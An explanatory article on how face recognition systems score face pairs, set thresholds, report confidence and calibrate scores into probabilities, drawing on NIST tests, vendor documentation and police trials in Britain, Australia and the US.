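# Confident errors in face recognition, and whether confidence scores hold up under attack and changed conditions

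## How face recognition compares two faces and makes mistakes

Face recognition automatically compares faces in photographs or video, usually to judge whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to try to identify people caught on camera. Each of these uses relies on comparing two face images, which produces a number. People often mistake this number for the probability that the two faces belong to the same person.

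### From photograph to score

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public benchmarks of face recognition algorithms, describes how the software processes a picture. A detector first finds the face. The software then locates landmarks, such as the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until those points are in standard positions. It crops away most of what surrounds the face and passes the result to a deep neural network, a program that developers train on large numbers of example faces. The network turns the pixels into a template, which is a list of often several hundred numbers.

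Developers train the network to produce similar templates from two photographs of one person and dissimilar templates from photographs of two people. They mostly don't specify how it should do this, and no number in the template measures anything as simple as the width of a nose. Later steps don't correct early mistakes. If the landmark step puts an eye where the eyebrow is, the template will describe a badly tilted face.

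Many systems then compare two templates by the cosine of the angle between them. For templates a and b with n numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when the two templates point in the same direction.

Suppose each template has only three numbers. A passport photo gives a = (1, 2, 2) and a live photo at the gate gives b = (2, 1, 2). The top of the fraction is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each template has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. If a different traveller presents the same passport and the live photo gives c = (2, 2, −1), the top becomes 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. The lengths are still 3, so the cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44.

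Finally, the system compares this similarity score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, it reports the first pair as a match and the second as a non-match. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy. The formula does not account for how often pairs that score 0.89 show the same person, so a score of 0.89 does not mean there is an 89% chance that they do.

### Two ways to be wrong

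Verification, or one-to-one comparison, compares a face with one claimed identity, such as a traveller's face with a passport photo. A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold. The false match rate (FMR), which some papers call the false accept rate, is the share of different-person comparisons where this happens. A false non-match occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons where this happens. Grother cites Apple's claim that Face ID on its phones has an FMR of about one in a million, with a higher chance of a false match for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

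An FMR of one in a million means that the system wrongly matches about one in every million comparisons of different people. This is easy to mistake for the share of reported matches that are wrong, which also depends on how many impostors try to use the system.

The two rates pull against each other because the scores overlap. Imagine that comparisons between different people give scores in a bell curve centred on 0.10, and comparisons of the same person give a bell curve centred on 0.60, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. (These are invented curves, and good algorithms separate the two groups much better.) The upper tail of the first curve runs into the lower tail of the second. Wherever the owner puts the threshold, it cuts through both tails:

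| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.35 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 0.40 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.003% | 16% |

Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds false non-matches. Reducing both requires a better algorithm or better photographs, which move the curves further apart. The same trade-off holds for fingerprints, and NIST explains in a report on a fingerprint algorithm that a single figure, such as a hit rate, cannot describe accuracy because each threshold has its own pair of error rates.

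The curves also differ from one algorithm to the next, so a raw score means little on its own. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with the scores that four algorithms gave them. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them, because about one in 500 comparisons of different people reached that score. A 2024 algorithm from IDEMIA gave 6803.72, also a strong match.

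False non-matches and false matches tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when, for example, a photograph is too dark or nobody adjusted the camera for a very tall person. False matches come mainly from faces that are alike, and they occur even in pristine images. Sharp, well-lit photographs therefore protect much better against false non-matches than against false matches.

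### Searching a gallery

Identification, or one-to-many search, starts without a claimed identity. The system searches a stored gallery for faces similar to the one in a new image, called the probe. Many algorithms do this by comparing the probe with every gallery face and sorting the scores. The output is a candidate list, with the most similar faces first.

Without a threshold, a search always returns a top candidate, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. In his example, a search returns eight faces with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search returns one face.

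False matches become more likely as galleries grow, because a larger group of strangers contains a closer lookalike. With the invented curves above, the most similar stranger in a gallery of 1,000 would score around 0.42 on average. In a gallery of a million, the most similar stranger would average about 0.59, nearly the same as a typical comparison of two photos of the same person, so first place in the list is weak evidence by itself.

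Whether to use a threshold depends on the job. NIST (2021) calls a search with the threshold set to zero an "investigation", in which a human reviews the candidates, and gives police work after an event as an example. It recommends a threshold above zero for automated uses, such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and people seldom step in. An operator can also change the threshold mid-search. In an example that Grother links to Clearview AI, a company that sells face search, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and lowering the threshold to 42 produces two "leads" with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

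One-to-many search has its own pair of error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold. Innovatrics' *False Negative Identification Rate (FNIR)* defines FNIR, the miss rate, as the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right face scores below the threshold or ranks outside the top R candidates. A longer candidate list can therefore lower the miss rate without improving the algorithm.

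If a search really is N separate comparisons, and each has the same independent chance of a false match, then:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At an FMR of one in a million, about 1% of searches for someone who is not in a gallery of 10,000 people raise a false alarm. In a gallery of 12 million, the expected number of false matches is 12 per search, and a false alarm is practically certain. Holding FPIR to 0.3% in that larger gallery would require an FMR of roughly one in four billion. A threshold that is strict enough for a border gate can therefore be far too loose for a national database. The formula is only a guide, since NIST warns that some search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons and need their own tests.

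### When the number claims to be a probability

Error rates describe a system's performance over many comparisons, but a reviewer looking at one result wants to know how far to trust that result. Systems often provide a number for this purpose. A system's stated confidence is any number that the system or its operator presents this way, whether or not it is a probability.

If a confidence score is presented as a probability, it can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the two faces do belong to the same person. Suppose a gate marks 1,000 comparisons "90% likely to be the same person". The gate is well calibrated at that level if about 900 of them are the same person, but if only 700 are, its stated probability is too high.

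Even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes, some with high confidence and some with low. A confident error is a wrong decision with high stated confidence. For example, a search might name the wrong sister with 98% confidence. If it had named her with 55% confidence, the result would have been a hedged error, and the reviewer would have had a reason to doubt it.

A system's calibration depends on the images and people it is used on. Distribution shift is a difference between these and the images and people its developers tuned it on, as when a system tuned on passport portraits is connected to a ceiling camera. Bad images can raise scores and cause false matches, as well as lower scores and cause misses. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a different person's face, and in his slides both FMR and FNMR rise as a head turns away from the camera. He advises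 keeping images of very small faces out of the network.

Sometimes people create the difference deliberately, using an adversarial input, which is an image altered or made so that a model gives a wrong result. For instance, a person blends his portrait with an accomplice's, and the accomplice submits the blend with a passport application. If the office accepts it, both may be able to travel on one passport. Other attackers try to impersonate someone by raising the score against that person, or to dodge recognition by lowering the score against their own stored photograph.

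### How accurate the leading algorithms are now

In its ongoing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), NIST runs developers' algorithms on image sets it does not release. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by a competing vendor, reports the one-to-one results as of October 2026, with one algorithm for each of 451 developers. Each row below gives the share of same-person comparisons that an algorithm missed at a fixed false match rate. "Median" is the middle developer's result.

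| Images compared | False match rate | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa portrait and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
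| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The mugshots are frontal, controlled photos of adults, with a median of 105 pixels between the eyes. Border photos are taken with webcams under time pressure and average 38 pixels. No operator supervises the photos taken at the kiosks, where many faces tilt downwards and some pictures cut off part of the face or include other people. On the kiosk photos, the best algorithm misses about one comparison in 30, and the median algorithm misses about one in eight.

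The choice of algorithm matters almost as much as the camera. Turning the head by 45° or more barely changes the best algorithm's miss rate but multiplies the median miss rate across algorithms by five. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer ranked 112th on border photos in the March 2026 round, with a miss rate of 1.08%, roughly four times the best figure in the table. A miss rate of 0.2% applies to the best algorithm on good photographs, not to face recognition in general.

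For one-to-many search, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm came first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities. The press release gives no error rates. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives an older result from the same test, under its former name. With 12 million mugshots, the best algorithm missed 0.12% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 0.3%. This is probably the result behind Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, which credited IDEMIA with matching 99.88% in early 2023.

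According to Grother, very poor images, injury, children and long gaps in time remain hard. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. Grother says face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and nobody has manipulated it. Even then he makes exceptions, including for twins. The person must also be in the gallery, which is often what the searcher is trying to find out.

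## Reading a confidence score and choosing a threshold

Face recognition vendors display very different numbers as "confidence." Some show the raw similarity score, some rescale it to a range of their own, and some convert it to the logarithm of a false match rate. A user can't interpret a "95" without knowing which of these it is.

### What vendors mean by confidence

A raw cosine score only ranks pairs of faces by similarity. Its error rate is unknown until someone measures how often two different people score that high. The direction of the scale also varies between products. SAFR's *How to adjust recognition thresholds through REST APIs*, a vendor's help page, describes a threshold on the distance between two faces. An administrator who raised it to make the system stricter would instead allow more difference between faces and increase the FMR.

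Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to developers, returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, using a formula that AWS does not publish. *Rekognition face matching*, an AWS document on the service's intended uses, defines the ends of the scale only as very little and very high similarity. It also reports that iBeta, an outside laboratory, tested the service at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit photographs of six demographic groups. In the worst group, about 1.2 in a million comparisons of different people passed the threshold, and about one in 3,500 same-person comparisons failed it, so a score of 95 did not mean a 5% chance of error. A customer with a dim doorway camera can't rely on iBeta's figures either, because AWS warns that such a camera will probably have different error rates from a phone used for a selfie.

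AWS's documentation makes its face-matching scores easy to misread. *SearchFaces*, a reference page for developers, calls the number attached to a match "similarity" in one sentence and "confidence" in the next. *CompareFaces* lists a separate "confidence" value, which concerns only whether the software has found a face in the picture. A developer who displays that value by mistake could show 99.9 beside photographs of two strangers, because both plainly contain faces. For objects such as palm trees, *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* defines confidence as the probability that the label is correct. It does not define the face similarity score this way, though it does say that the comparison measures "the likelihood" that two faces belong to one person.

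Other vendors tie their scores to an error rate. Innovatrics computes its score as

score = −10 × log₁₀(FMR)

so 30 corresponds to an FMR of about one in 1,000, 40 to one in 10,000, and every further ten points to a tenfold drop. Aware's *Comparison Scores*, the guide to another vendor's software, leaves out the factor of ten, so one in 10,000 is a score of 4. With either product, a user can conclude how rarely two strangers scored that high in the vendor's own data. Innovatrics warns that a customer's images will give different rates and that the customer will have to adjust the threshold. It also describes a score of 500 as only a "slightly better" match than 50. Taken literally, the formula would make 500 an FMR of one in 10⁵⁰, which nobody could measure, so very high scores are best read as a ranking.

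None of these numbers is the chance that a particular match is wrong. Working that out takes a further step, conversion to a probability.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose an office door compares each visitor's face with the photo on a badge. The owner should decide how many false matches are acceptable before choosing a score threshold. According to Aware, a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 is typical for one-to-one matching. If people try to enter on someone else's badge 200 times a year, one of them would get in every 50 years on average. But a thief can choose the badge of a colleague who looks like him, so he is more likely to be falsely matched than a stranger picked at random. Suppose the owner therefore chooses a rate of one in 100,000.

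The next step is to collect scores for pairs of different people, using images like those the door's camera will take. AWS recommends gathering a representative set of pairs and labelling each as a match or a non-match. The owner could photograph 1,000 employees at the door and compare each picture with the badge photos of the other 999, which gives 999,000 impostor scores. Photographs from a studio or the vendor's website would not show how the system performs at this door.

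The statisticians' "rule of three" helps check whether such a test is large enough. If n independent comparisons produce no false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Evidence for an FMR of one in 100,000 therefore requires at least 300,000 comparisons without a false match, and one in a million requires three million. The 999,000 office scores are weaker evidence than the same number of pairs drawn from separate people, because each employee appears in nearly 2,000 of them.

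The owner then sorts the impostor scores from highest to lowest. With a target of one in 100,000, about ten of the 999,000 may pass, so the owner sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, perhaps 0.47. Because ten is a small count, a repeat of the test could easily find six or fifteen pairs above the same threshold. With a product like Innovatrics', the owner can start at the vendor's figure of 50 and count the impostor pairs that reach it. If 30 do, that threshold accepts three times as many as the target for this door allows.

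The owner still has to find out how many rightful employees the threshold shuts out. To do this, the owner scores each door photo against the same person's badge photo and counts the scores below 0.47. If 2% are below the threshold and 1,000 employees arrive each morning, the system will wrongly reject about 20 of them. Better lighting might fix this, as might storing several photos of each person, which AWS suggests where conditions vary a lot. The owner can also lower the threshold, but then has to work out the new FMR from the impostor scores.

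AWS also advises customers to retest periodically, because their images or the service may change. A threshold of 0.47 applies only to the software version and camera position it was chosen for.

### What a larger gallery does to the threshold

A threshold that works for one-to-one checks at a door produces far more false matches in a one-to-many search. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, each search of a gallery of 10 million faces is expected to produce 10 false matches (10,000,000 × 0.000001).

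If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N stay below the threshold is (1 − FMR)^N, so FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. Here FPIR is 99.995%, so only about one search in 22,000 for a person who isn't in the gallery would return no match.

An owner usually needs to use the formula in reverse, to find the FMR that a tolerable FPIR requires. When the tolerable FPIR is small, the required FMR is close to FPIR / N. To keep false alarms to one search in 100 in this gallery, the FMR must be about one in a billion. That corresponds to a score of 90 on Innovatrics' scale, but the vendor's published table stops at 80. By the rule of three, supporting an FMR that low would take three billion independent comparisons with no false matches.

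Aware's software makes the correction automatically by subtracting the logarithm of the gallery size from the score in a search. For 10 million faces it subtracts 7, so a one-to-one score of 9 becomes a search score of 2, which stands for an FPIR of one in 100. Aware's guide wrongly gives gallery size divided by 10^s as the probability that a match with score s is false. For a gallery of a million and a score of 5, the result is 10, which is the expected number of strangers who score that high and cannot be a probability. At a score of 6 the expected number is one. Aware calls a false match at that score "all but guaranteed", but if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

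Treating the comparisons as independent is a simplification. The same probe is used in all N comparisons, so if it is blurred, or the face in it resembles many others, many scores rise together. Galleries also contain relatives, and often several photographs of one person. This clustering doesn't change the average of ten false matches per search, but it does change how those matches are distributed across searches. Some searches might return forty strangers and others none. In that case, the formula overstates how many searches raise a false alarm and does not show that a few people will set off many.

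### A test on the street

The effects of threshold and clustering both appeared when the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the NeoFace software then used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). On five days in the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked among the crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Most were hired through agencies for film extras, and some were police cadets. The testers later replayed the video against a watchlist. They put the volunteers on the watchlist to count correct alerts, and used only custody photographs of other people, about 178,000 of them, to count false alerts. Each count is based on about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

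| Threshold | Walks correctly recognised | Walks causing a false alert | Volunteers falsely matched | Estimated false alerts with 10,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 6 | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 15 | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 | 0.065% |

Changing the threshold by 0.08, a difference that would look trivial on a screen, raised false alerts from none to about 46 in 4,000 walks and cut missed recognitions from 21% to 6%. At the vendor's default threshold of 0.60, loosening the settings that control which faces the software processes raised correct recognitions to 89% and false alerts to 0.30%, so the threshold alone does not determine the error rates.

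The last column gives the estimated false alert rate for a watchlist of 10,000 photographs. Police watchlists were much smaller than the test's, so Mansfield divided the test's rate by 17.8. With the looser settings at 0.60, this comes to about one false alert per 6,000 people. A crowd of 35,000, his estimate for one of the days on Oxford Street, would produce about six false alerts, or at most one or two at 0.62.

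The true rate of false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 may be above zero. By the rule of three, seeing none in 4,000 walks is compatible with a rate as high as 0.075% on the big watchlist, or 0.004% on one of 10,000, which agrees with the limit in the table. In a companion test with still photographs, one pair of strangers scored 0.653, which is above the threshold. A pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, well within the usual range for images of the same person.

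The British Home Office used a threshold of 0.64 in a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces and no incorrect alerts, against a target of 0.1%. That result can rule out a rate above roughly 0.04%, so the trial met its target, but it was too small to show a rate as low as one in 25,000.

False matches in the still photographs were also concentrated among a few volunteers. Ten comparisons between strangers scored above 0.60, and they came from pictures of four volunteers. One of the four matched five different people on the list, and Mansfield could not find out why. If the comparisons had been independent, ten false matches would nearly always have involved nine or ten different volunteers.

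In all of the roughly 4,000 still-photo searches, the right person came first on the candidate list when that person was in the gallery. But in 13 of them, the right person's score was below the 0.653 that a stranger had reached, so no single threshold would have kept every true match and rejected every stranger.

Lower thresholds affected some groups more than others. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false alert were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference at 0.60 and judged the system equitable at that threshold and above, but I'd be cautious about that finding.

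Only six people had a false alert at that threshold, four Black and two Asian, which is too few to show that the groups fare equally. He advised police to keep the threshold at 0.60 or above where they can.

### Wrong alerts per scan and wrong alerts per alert

Police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live recognition in 2026 with NeoFace M40, from the same vendor. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the police figures for the first three months, and Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the totals after the trial closed on 31 October. The last row below is calculated by division.

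| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police published false alerts as a share of scans, which is the right figure for a passer-by who wonders how likely the cameras are to pick him out by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that were false, which was about one in 32 over the whole trial. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should report both figures because they measure different things.

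The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many listed people walk past. If the police had parked the same vans, with the same software and threshold, beside crowds with a tenth as many listed people, there would have been about 28 correct alerts instead of 283. The number of wrong alerts would have stayed at roughly nine, so nearly a quarter of all alerts would have been wrong.

Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* mislabels the 0.00065% as a false match rate (FMR), when it is much closer to an FPIR. An FMR is the share of comparisons that produce a false match, and every scan compared one face with thousands. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the alert list at around 4,000 people, while AAP's *AI assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts it at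 8,000. Even with the smaller list, the trial made about 5.5 billion comparisons, for an FMR of roughly one in 600 million.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected to the police figure on other grounds. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports his view that the error rate will be known only after the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. But a court may acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly, so convictions help show whether the arrests were justified but don't measure how accurately the system matched faces. The police commissioner said that none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested and that each case ended in a conversation.

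None of these figures includes the miss rate. Western Australia Police Force describes its threshold as "conservative" without giving the value, and doesn't report how many listed people walked past unrecognised. Mansfield could count misses because he had sent the volunteers past the cameras himself. Without a similar exercise, nobody can say how many listed people went unrecognised in exchange for the low number of wrong alerts.

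### The 2018 dispute over Rekognition

A well-known dispute over a threshold began in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon Rekognition on the US Congress. It searched 25,000 public arrest photographs for matches to pictures of all 535 members, and the service wrongly matched 28 members. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) reprints part of the reply by Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon Web Services. He wrote that the default threshold of 80% was good for many general uses but wrong for public safety, where Amazon recommended 99%.

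The "80%" setting in the ACLU's test bore little resemblance to a probability. The searches made about 13.4 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 errors was a single false match, the FMR at that setting was around one in 480,000. That rate would be respectable for controlling entry to an office. But because the test compared each member of Congress with 25,000 faces, it still produced a false match for one member in 19.

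Wood said that Amazon had rerun the test at 99% and that misidentifications had dropped to zero. The CCTV User Group says Amazon's gallery held 850,000 faces. A larger gallery makes false matches more likely, so the result is good support for his claim that the higher threshold removes them. It does not show how many true matches the higher threshold would lose. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, repeated the ACLU's test two years later and acknowledged that its version could not measure missed matches either. At 80%, it found an average of 32 members of Congress wrongly matched, slightly more than the ACLU had.

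Amazon's advice had not been consistent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon guided police to use a threshold of at least 95%, not 99%. *About Face*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, points to an earlier Amazon blog post, written with a police client, that used 85%. The ACLU had tested the default threshold, while Amazon had tested the one it thought a careful customer should choose. Both results can be correct, and the dispute was about whether police would change the default.

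CompareFaces still has a default threshold of 80, so it returns only matches at or above that score unless the developer sets another value. For face searches in video, AWS's *FaceSearchSettings* also gives 80 as the default and raises any lower setting to 80.

According to ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition*, Amazon later proposed that police use should require both a 99% threshold and human review. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* also recommends 99% for public safety, but says 80% is acceptable for a personal photo collection, where a few mistakes do little harm. It adds that even a 99% similarity "does not guarantee" a match. The document on intended uses, current as of October 2024, gives 95 as an example for checking identity documents and 80 for finding people in films and photo albums. It also records a moratorium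 on police use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, so much of the police use covered by the 99% advice is now banned.

AWS gives no false match rate for a threshold of 99 in either document. A customer who adopts that threshold still has to measure how often images of different people score 99 or higher in the customer's own data, and that measurement will not cover images altered to get past the threshold.

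## Turning a score into a probability and checking it

To turn a similarity score into the probability that two faces belong to the same person, an analyst needs a measurement of how often same-person pairs and different-person pairs get that score. The analyst also needs an estimate of how likely a match was before the comparison. A vendor can help with the measurement, but the estimate depends on where and why someone ran the comparison.

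### The likelihood ratio and the base rate

A score's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that score if the faces belong to the same person, divided by the probability of getting it if they belong to different people. The invented bell curves used earlier are centred on 0.10 for different people and 0.60 for the same person. At a score of 0.35 the curves are equally high, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence either way. At 0.534 the same-person curve is 10,000 times as high as the different-person curve, so the likelihood ratio is 10,000.

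Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what the analyst knew beforehand:

odds of a match after the comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of a match divided by the probability of no match. Suppose other evidence leaves an even chance that a suspect is the man on a film, and his photograph gets a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by this ratio gives odds of 10,000, which is a probability of 99.99%. Now suppose the man on the film could be any of a million residents, and the score is the only evidence that he is the suspect. The odds start at 1 to 999,999 and rise to about 1 to 100, so the probability of a match is about 1%.

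| Probability before the comparison | Probability after a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

The photographs, the software and the score are the same in every row, so a score alone cannot determine the probability that a match is correct. A vendor that prints "99.99%" beside a match has assumed a starting probability, perhaps without telling the user what it was.

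A likelihood ratio also differs from a false match rate (FMR), although both describe how unusual a score is among strangers. On the invented curves, about one in 140,000 different-person comparisons scores 0.534 or more. That rate includes higher scores that are much stronger evidence, so treating 140,000 as the likelihood ratio for a score of 0.534 would overstate the evidence by a factor of 14.

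### Fitting the conversion

Real scores don't come with known curves, so an analyst has to estimate the conversion from labelled pairs, ideally ones like those the system will meet. The commonest method is logistic calibration, which fits two numbers, a and b, to the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

where p is the probability of a match. The part in brackets is the natural logarithm of the odds. The method assumes that this logarithm rises in a straight line with the score, which is why some researchers call it linear calibration. A computer tries values of a and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

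The straight line is exactly right for the invented curves. If half the labelled pairs are matches, a is 50 and b is −17.5. A score of 0.534 then gives 50 × 0.534 − 17.5 = 9.2, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99%.

That probability is correct only where half the comparisons are matches, as in the labelled set. To use the fit elsewhere, the analyst subtracts the log odds of a match in the labelled set, which are zero here, and adds the log odds of a match where the system will be used. If one comparison in a million is a match there, those log odds are −13.8. The total is then 9.2 − 13.8 = −4.6, which again gives a probability of about 1%.

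*Score Calibration in Face Recognition* (2014) tested linear calibration on face images from mobile phones and surveillance cameras. The calibrated scores were less misleading as likelihood ratios than the raw scores, and adding information about the images to the calibration also improved recognition. But a straight line can fit well in the middle of the range and badly at the ends. In speaker recognition, Brummer, van Leeuwen and Swart (2014) note in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* that linear methods are accurate only over a limited range of thresholds. This matters for faces because the likelihood ratios people act on tend to be very high.

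Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of a match, so it doesn't need the straight line. If six pairs, in rising order of score, are different, same, different, different, same and same, the computer starts by giving each pair a 0 for different or a 1 for same. The second pair's 1 is higher than the 0s of the third and fourth, which breaks the rule, so the computer pools those three pairs and gives each their average, 1/3. The estimated chances of a match are then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, which never fall as the score rises.

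The two highest-scoring pairs in the example now have a probability of 100% based on only two observations, and no starting probability, however low, would lower that figure. An analyst who uses isotonic regression needs many pairs with extreme scores, or a rule that keeps the output away from 0 and 1.

### Using every score in a search

Both methods convert one score at a time. In a search this ignores evidence, because the person in the probe can be at most one of the people in the gallery. A high score for George should count for less if Paul's score is nearly as high.

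Working at the Canada Border Services Agency, Gorodnichy and Hoshino (2010), in *Calibrated Confidence Scoring for Biometric Identification*, derived a function that takes in all the gallery's scores at once. Written with likelihood ratios, the confidence that the probe shows person i is

cᵢ = pᵢ × LRᵢ / (p₁ × LR₁ + … + pₙ × LRₙ + q)

Here pᵢ is the chance, before the search, that the probe shows person i, and q is the chance that it shows someone who isn't enrolled. All the pᵢ and q together add up to 1.

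Their example uses iris recognition, where software turns each eye into a string of zeros and ones and counts the digits that differ between two strings. A visitor's six-digit string is identical to the first enrolled person's and differs from each of the other two in three places. The likelihood ratios are 5.6, 0.7 and 0.7. If the visitor must be one of the three, and each is equally likely beforehand, the confidences are 80%, 10% and 10%. But if half of all visitors aren't enrolled, the same formula gives a 56% chance that the visitor is the first person and a 30% chance that the visitor isn't enrolled.

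An operator rarely knows q. In *Score calibration for optimal biometric identification*, a shorter paper on the same function, Gorodnichy and Hoshino suggest trying several values of q and showing the range of results. That range could be very wide for police searches, where the person may well be missing from the gallery.

They tested the function on irises, with 595 probes and a gallery of 100 people. Everyone in the probes was enrolled, so they set q to 0. This table shows how often the people who received each level of confidence were the right ones:

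| Stated confidence | Comparisons | Right person | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536 | 536 | 100% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The function separated people better than the raw scores did. The equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, fell from 5.40% to 2.84%. But the confidences between 0.5 and 1 were much too high. Gorodnichy and Hoshino attributed this to the small number of cases and expected a larger test to show good calibration.

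The small sample is a poor explanation for the second row. If the 22 matches were independent and each had at least a 90% chance of being right, 12 or fewer would be right at most about once in 50,000 tests. The assumed shape of the score curves is a more likely cause. The function is exact only if the scores follow the binomial curves in its proof, and the real scores may have had fatter tails. The misfit appeared even though the researchers had fitted the curves to the same scores they tested on.

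### Measuring calibration

The usual way to check stated probabilities is to sort decisions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE), as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) defines it, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the decisions:

ECE = sum over bins of (decisions in bin / all decisions) × |share right − average confidence|

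Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.99, and 776 of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.70, and 160 are right.

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 776 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 936 | | | 0.036 |

The system's ECE was only 0.036, even though it made 24 wrong decisions at 99% confidence, where a well-calibrated system would have made about eight. More than half of the ECE comes from the doubtful decisions, which were right more often than their confidence scores indicated. A developer could lower the ECE most by raising the confidence of these doubtful decisions, but that would leave all 24 confident errors in place. ECE weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, although they can do very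 different amounts of harm.

The number of bins also changes the result. If an analyst put all 1,000 decisions in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.932 and the share correct 0.936, so the ECE would drop to 0.004 because the overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel. A system could even reach zero by giving every decision a confidence of 0.936, but a reviewer could not then use the scores to tell the 64 errors from the rest. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), a paper on language models, warns that a system that is always highly confident can get a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high.

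Log loss is harder to satisfy in this way. For each decision, the analyst takes the probability that the system gave to what turned out to be true, and averages the negative natural logarithms:

log loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to the true outcome)

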